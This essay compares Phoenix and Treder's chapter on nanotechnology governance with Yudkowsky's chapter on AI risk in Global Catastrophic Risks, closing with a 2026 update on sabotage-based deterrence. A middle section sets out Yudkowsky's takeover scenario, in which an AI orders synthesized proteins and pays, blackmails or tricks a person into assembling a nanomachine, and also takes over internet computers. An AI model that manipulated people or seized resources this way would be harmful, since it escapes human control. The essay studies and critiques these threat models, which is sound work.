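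A hidden factory making a kilogram of products a day would be dangerous, because in a year it could make 365,000 one-gram flying robots. It could also grow from a kilogram a day to a tonne a day in ten doublings. If each doubling took three days, that would take a month, and an inspector who came once a year could miss the whole build-up. Inspection might still help against a state preparing for a large war, but finding every small factory would take something close to total surveillance, and giving inspectors that much access would bring back the danger of dictatorship.

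### From global administration to hobbyists

Phoenix had been thinking about how to control nanotechnology since the Center began. In December 2002, his *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (Phoenix, 2002) divided the work among three kinds of organisation. "Guardians", such as police forces and armies, provide security and may use force and deception. Commercial firms trade honestly and compete. "Information" groups, such as the volunteers who write free software, give away things that cost almost nothing to copy. He thought no organisation could follow all three codes of conduct at once, so each kind would have to do its own part.

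Phoenix also wanted everyone to have access to a nanofactory with some limits on what it could make. He reasoned that people who could not get a legal one would get an uncontrolled one on the black market, and that smuggling would be impossible to prevent. The Foresight Institute's *Administering nanotechnology*, an earlier sketch of the scheme, included a political reason for involving all three groups: any group left out would try to sabotage the policy.

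Phoenix and Treder developed the scheme in "Three Systems of Action" (2003), which calls the systems taking, trading and sharing. In the extracts reproduced by a Finnish blog, *Kolme systeemiä* (2005), they argue that guardians are needed because the other two will not always take precautions, firms because somebody has to pay, and information groups because neither guardians nor firms will spread the benefits widely enough.

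That October, Treder presented what was apparently the same paper, under an earlier title, at a conference in Darmstadt. In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), he and Phoenix called for an international body to oversee the technology. They believed no existing body could do this, and Treder said creating a new one might take as long as twenty years.

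Dividing the work makes sense, but only the guardians would have weapons. Phoenix wanted a nanotechnology police force with broad powers over people and property, and thought it crucial that the force be incorruptible. He knew that organisations overreach and expected the others to push back eventually. But he warned that nanotechnology would develop too fast for slow corrections, and he did not say who could restrain the guardians in the meantime.

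By 2006 Phoenix and Treder were more openly worried about monopoly. They told Cascio that no nation, bloc or company should have sole control of the technology, and that even a locked-down planet under a dictator would not be safe, because somebody in power might be "insanely stupid". They wanted some regulation from above and some control that emerged from below.

In 2014 Phoenix went further and judged open development by hobbyists and academics safer than a secret government programme like the wartime Manhattan Project. He thought open development would have no military component, would give society time to adjust, and would make it less likely that one country gained a dangerous lead. GiveWell recorded this as a reversal of his previous position. In 2003 he and Treder had thought that research leading to advanced nanotechnology would probably need careful monitoring and control.

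Phoenix's new position is hard to reconcile with his view that attack is much easier than defence. If he is right about attack, open development lowers the risk that one country dominates but gives dangerous machines to more people. His answer seems to be that hobbyists would progress slowly, since a full nanofactory would need more money and coordination than they had. He was also reassured by biotechnology, where people have not pursued many of the possible dangerous uses. But a government could read the hobbyists' results and finish the work in secret. Phoenix himself was not certain, and wanted a group of experts to check whether the technology was too dangerous even for open development.

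### Caplan's objection to world government

The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the book's next chapter, thinks world government is the most dangerous political development to avoid. He points out that Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and that their regimes softened because their successors were less committed. Those successors could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Under a world government there would be no other country to compare with, so a totalitarian regime might last indefinitely.

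Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve guesswork, but they show how much he would dislike Phoenix and Treder's central institution. Still, he accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. By his figures, a single world state would add 20 percentage points to the overall risk of lasting totalitarianism, so it would have to reduce the risk of something equally bad by at least as much. Phoenix and Treder think war or dictatorship is probable this century, so they might accept that tradeoff if they could find a trustworthy institution.

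Caplan also doubts that anyone could conquer the world with a breakthrough in nanotechnology, because modern communications would make it hard to keep a monopoly for long enough. The objection is fair if the factories multiply slowly, but if they double every few days, a rival could learn the design and still be too far behind.

In August 2008 Caplan wrote on Econlib that the book had not scared him, and that only nuclear war gave him pause. He was not sure that any of the other risks, including nanotechnology, threatened his readers' lives more than air travel did. He gave no specific reason for dismissing nanotechnology, so the remark is evidence of little more than his opinion.

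### What governments did

Governments did very little about molecular manufacturing beyond the National Academies' review. In 2015 Open Philanthropy found no focused programme to develop it. The Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* had urged arms control and non-proliferation bodies to address nanotechnology weapons, but no treaty or inspectorate for nanofactories is known to exist.

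This inaction has done no visible harm, because there are no nanofactories to inspect. Open Philanthropy suggested that policy research might be better left until experts agreed more about whether the technology could work and when. That is reasonable if there will be plenty of warning, but Phoenix thought a secret programme might need only ten years to build a nanofactory, and Treder thought an international administration might take twenty to set up. If both were right, and governments waited for such a programme to begin before setting up the administration, it would be ready ten years after the first nanofactory.

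## How the chapter compares with Yudkowsky's on artificial intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote chapter 15 of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk", which is also about a machine that nobody had built in 2008. Like Phoenix and Treder, he describes a technology that could increase its own power, and he thinks that whoever gets it first might determine everyone else's future. He differs from them on who would do the harm and what could prevent it.

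Yudkowsky treats an AI as an "optimization process", a system that steers the world towards a few of a vast number of possible outcomes. Human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so he sees no reason to expect an AI to care about people unless its makers know how to build one that does. He calls an AI that cares about people "Friendly AI".

Yudkowsky thinks an AI's makers could fail in two ways. They might choose a bad goal, or they might choose a good one and write code that pursues something else. For example, they might train an AI to value smiling human faces. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by doing things people like, so it seems to work. Once it is much more powerful, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

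In Phoenix and Treder's chapter, the harm comes from people, because a nanofactory makes whatever its owner tells it to, which could include weapons. Yudkowsky describes a disaster that could happen even if the makers of the AI meant well. He compares them with the early communists, many of them idealists who expected their revolution to improve workers' lives.

The editors put nanotechnology under "hostile acts" and AI under "unintended consequences", though they admit that such sorting is often fairly arbitrary. It is arbitrary here, because Phoenix and Treder also fear that autonomous weapons could start a war by accident.

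### Copying and self-improvement

Nanofactories multiply by building copies of themselves. If the copies are no better than the original, the doubling time stays about the same until energy or materials run short. Yudkowsky's AI would instead rewrite its own program. A better program might also be better at finding the next improvement, so each improvement could come faster than the last.

Yudkowsky explains the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006. It went through about 1,200 generations of neutrons every two minutes, so the reaction doubled in that time (1.0006^1200 ≈ 2).

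Yudkowsky applies the same idea to self-improvement. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement produces a total of about 1,670 (1/(1 − 0.9994)) before the process stops. At 1.0006, the total keeps growing. Fermi's team had added uranium and graphite slowly and steadily, and by analogy, slow progress by AI researchers would not rule out a sudden jump by an AI.

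The analogy shows how a jump could happen, but it is weak evidence that one will. Fermi could calculate which layer of the pile would take k past 1, but nobody could do that for an AI, and the AI's equivalent of k might fall again as the easy improvements ran out. Yudkowsky has other reasons for expecting a jump. An AI might suddenly acquire far more hardware, for example by taking over computers on the internet. Also, human brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans can do vastly more.

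Both chapters present a small lead as dangerous, but their timescales are very different. Phoenix and Treder think a lead of a few months might be decisive. Yudkowsky imagines one AI reaching nanotechnology six hours before another and using it to disable its rival's research. If factories doubled every three days, a six-hour lead would give the leader only 6% more of them. They would have to double every 1.8 hours for the leader to have ten times as many.

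However, the leading AI may not need more factories if it can stop its rival from building any. Yudkowsky thinks a machine could run a million times as fast as a human brain, which would give it nearly 700 years of thinking time in six hours. His case for a decisive lead therefore depends more on fast thought, whereas Phoenix and Treder's depends more on fast production.

Yudkowsky was also more careful about dates. Phoenix and Treder predicted when nanofactories would arrive, and their prediction has done badly so far. Yudkowsky gave no date for AI and warned that people could not rely on being warned far in advance. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but was not "willing to offer narrow confidence intervals" on how fast an AI would improve. This caution was sensible, but it makes his chapter harder to test.

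### From a fast mind to a nanofactory

Yudkowsky argues that a fast artificial intelligence would look for "rapid infrastructure", meaning ways to act on the physical world at large scale and at its own speed. This is his answer to the objection that a fast mind inside a computer can do little if it has to wait for humans to act for it. His main example is molecular nanotechnology, because its tools would be fast and could copy themselves using atoms as ready-made parts.

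He offers one possible route:

1. The AI learns to design proteins that fold into the parts it needs.
2. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order. Some of them advertised a 72-hour turnaround.
3. It pays, blackmails or tricks somebody into mixing the vials when they arrive.
4. The proteins form a crude machine in liquid, which takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
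5. That machine builds a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky thought this might take about a week once the AI could solve the protein-folding problem. He stressed that this was only a route he had thought of, and that a much faster mind might find a better one.

If each order takes 72 hours, only two fit into a week, so the designs would have to work almost the first time. Thinking quickly helps the AI less if it has to run experiments and wait for the results than if it can calculate what the molecules will do. The National Academies doubted that anyone could yet make such calculations reliably. The route also includes the step from soft machines to stiff ones that worried Richard Jones.

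AI has since become very good at predicting how proteins fold and at designing new ones, but no one has built a nanofactory. This suggests that protein folding was not the main obstacle, though it does not refute Yudkowsky, since today's systems do not think a million times faster than people. An AI without nanotechnology could still use ordinary factories and robots, but people would have more time to respond.

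Phoenix and Treder say much less about AI. They call fully artificial intelligences a likely consequence of computers built with nanotechnology, and refer the reader to Yudkowsky for the danger of badly chosen goals. They could have said more about how the two technologies are connected. They expect most of the work of developing smart weapons to be writing software, so an AI that could write it would remove one of the main delays in the arms race they describe.

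Yudkowsky describes what might happen if Phoenix and Treder's remedies worked. In his scenario, a benign group of governments develops nanotechnology, prevents accidents, builds defences against hostile replicators, and gives the public configurable blocks instead of unrestricted factories. But very powerful computers are among the first and apparently safest things to make, and they spread. Somebody then uses one to build an unfriendly AI by brute force, without understanding how the AI works.

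Phoenix and Treder's plan has a serious problem in that its blocks, each of which could hold a computer, would supply the hardware that worried Yudkowsky.

### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky sorts ways of reducing risk by how much cooperation they need. A unanimous strategy fails if one person or small group defects, and he considers such strategies unworkable. A majority strategy needs most people or countries to take part, and may take decades. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place.

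He does not apply this division to Phoenix and Treder's remedies, but it shows how much they depend on the offence-defence balance:

| Remedy | If defence is cheap | If attack is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Reform existing governments | Majority | Close to unanimous |
| Research defences openly | Local to begin, majority to deploy | The same, but may not be enough |
| Give civilians blocks and restrict nanofactories | Majority | Close to unanimous, since one leaked factory could be copied |
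| Create a central world power | Hardly needed | Majority if by agreement, local if by conquest |

Yudkowsky remarks that raising $100 million is hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. By coincidence, $100 million was also the low end of the estimated cost of a programme that Phoenix and Treder thought might produce a nanofactory. If they were right, one well-funded project could create the danger, but controlling it would take the cooperation of most of the world.

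Yudkowsky hopes that one AI project could also provide protection against hostile AI. If the first sufficiently powerful AI is Friendly, it might be able to stop anyone from building a hostile one. The project would have to succeed on its first attempt, before anyone less careful finished. If AI turns out to improve slowly, he thinks it should be possible to switch to a majority strategy, in which most AIs are Friendly and help contain the rest.

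An AI able to stop every rival would have much the same power as Phoenix and Treder's central institution. They don't explain how to keep the institution from becoming oppressive, and Yudkowsky doesn't know how to make the AI Friendly. But he is clearer that his unsolved problem is the central one, and he says researchers must solve it before anyone builds the AI.

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to gain much time by controlling equipment. He thought the computers needed for AI were already everywhere and only knowledge was missing, whereas the danger Phoenix and Treder describe begins when somebody builds a machine that does not yet exist. At a conference in Oxford in July 2008, speaking just before Treder and Phoenix, Yudkowsky said that existing computers were powerful enough, according to Reason's *The End of Humanity*. In his chapter he neither supported restrictions on supercomputers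 nor planned to fight them.

### Which technology should come first

Yudkowsky thinks people can speed up or slow down a technology more easily than they can give it up, so he asks whether AI or nanotechnology should come first. He argues that a Friendly AI could help the world deal with nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would not make AI friendlier and its computers would make it easier to build AI carelessly. Other things being equal, he would therefore "greatly prefer" Friendly AI to come first.

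He also doubts that researchers could develop defences before nano-built weapons, as advocates of nanotechnology usually hoped. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. According to Reason magazine, Phoenix was already leaning the same way at the Oxford conference in 2008, where he thought offence looked much easier than defence.

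Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10% chance, and that a Friendly AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If AI comes first, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 80%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and it falls to 63% if nano-built computers also raise the risk from AI to 30%. Developing nanotechnology first would be as safe as developing AI first only if nanotechnology, or the extra time for research, cut the risk from AI to about 11%.

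Bostrom argued similarly in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI should come first because it could reduce the risks from nanotechnology. Umbrello and Baum reply that he assumes nanotechnology would be harmful on balance without an AI to guide it. They tentatively expect it to be beneficial, mainly because cheap solar power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might largely solve climate change.

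Their reply is only partly right. The sum above assumes only that nanotechnology carries some risk of catastrophe, which could be true even if it does more good than harm. Similarly, antibiotics might do far more good than harm, but a patient would still want the allergy test first. However, if early nanotechnology prevented a nuclear war or a climate disaster, that might outweigh the advantage of having AI first.

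Umbrello and Baum accept the point about computers. Faster hardware could shorten the time an AI takes to pass from below human ability to far above it, leaving people less time to train it to behave well. They cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who therefore wanted advanced AI developed as early as possible relative to nanotechnology and 3D printing. They add that sensors built with nanotechnology might help governments find dangerous AI projects, though with some loss of privacy. Overall, they count the effect on AI as one of the main harms of nanotechnology.

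Yudkowsky's argument supports putting *Friendly* AI first. An unfriendly AI would not protect anyone from nanotechnology, and might use it.

### How people ranked the risks in 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report an informal poll of people at the Oxford conference. The participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the medians:

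| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The participants therefore thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction, and more likely to cause a smaller catastrophe. Their median estimates for AI were the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a hostile superintelligence would be unlikely to stop before killing everyone. Their low estimates for nanotechnology accidents agree with Phoenix and Treder, who worried far more about weapons than about grey goo.

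The poll is weak evidence about the risks. Sandberg and Bostrom advise caution about the results. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they mention several biases that could have affected the guesses. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also probably more worried than most experts. Some of the medians are hard to reconcile, since participants put the chance of extinction at 4% for all wars but 5% for nanotechnology weapons alone.

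The poll had no question about dictatorship, so it cannot test Phoenix and Treder's claim that war or dictatorship was probable this century. Several participants added a totalitarian world government to the list themselves.

Bostrom (2009) still mentioned artificial intelligence and nanotechnology together, listing both among the most severe existential risks of the century. He thought nanotechnology might produce weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs.

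Seth Baum, Umbrello's later co-author, reviewed the book for the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2009. He was particularly glad that the editors had included "exotic" risks such as AI and nanotechnology, which had little institutional support for research. He thought their likelihoods were very difficult to estimate but that ignoring them might be dangerous, and he did not say which was worse.

### The comparison in 2026

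By December 2026, AI could match or beat skilled people at many kinds of intellectual work, and there was still no nanofactory. AI had come first, as Yudkowsky wanted, but without the assurance of friendliness that was his reason for wanting that order.

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting billions of numbers that no programmer sets by hand. Yudkowsky warned that such networks were opaque and that their inventors had not designed them with Friendly AI in mind. His "nightmare scenario" was a stock of mature, powerful techniques that could produce AI but not Friendly AI. Researchers can now explain some of what happens inside a network, and companies train their models to follow human wishes, but these methods are still imperfect, and people disagree about whether they can be made good enough.

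Yudkowsky was also right that more computing power would let people build AI with less understanding, but he has so far been wrong that they wouldn't need large, visible installations. Training a leading model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which may draw hundreds of megawatts. A nanofactory plant making a tonne of products a day would need about eight megawatts. Inspectors could therefore find a leading AI project more easily than the nanofactories that worried Phoenix and Treder. However, the finished model is a computer file, and a thief could run it on far fewer machines than its makers needed to train it.

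This visibility matters to the newest version of the pre-emption argument. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), in which states would deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, for example with cyberattacks. The three say they are not recommending attacks, and hope the threat would prevent both dangerous projects and escalation.

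Phoenix and Treder expected the leader to attack before its rivals caught up. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the rivals threaten to sabotage the leader's project before it is finished. This could be more stable, because the leader has a reason to slow down and the rivals need not start a war to stop the project. But they must be able to detect the project and damage it, which would be difficult with a nanofactory small enough to smuggle in a pocket.

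*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising, especially if there is good evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive lead is close. It also warns of military escalation and doubts that deterrence could halt AI permanently. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. The balance would then be dangerously unstable, much more like the one Phoenix and Treder feared.

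Governments could also slow the feedback loop by legally requiring developers to wait two or three months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In Yudkowsky's terms this would be a majority strategy, and it would work only if no developer outside the rules could gain a decisive lead during the wait. Phoenix and Treder thought a lead of about that length might be decisive.
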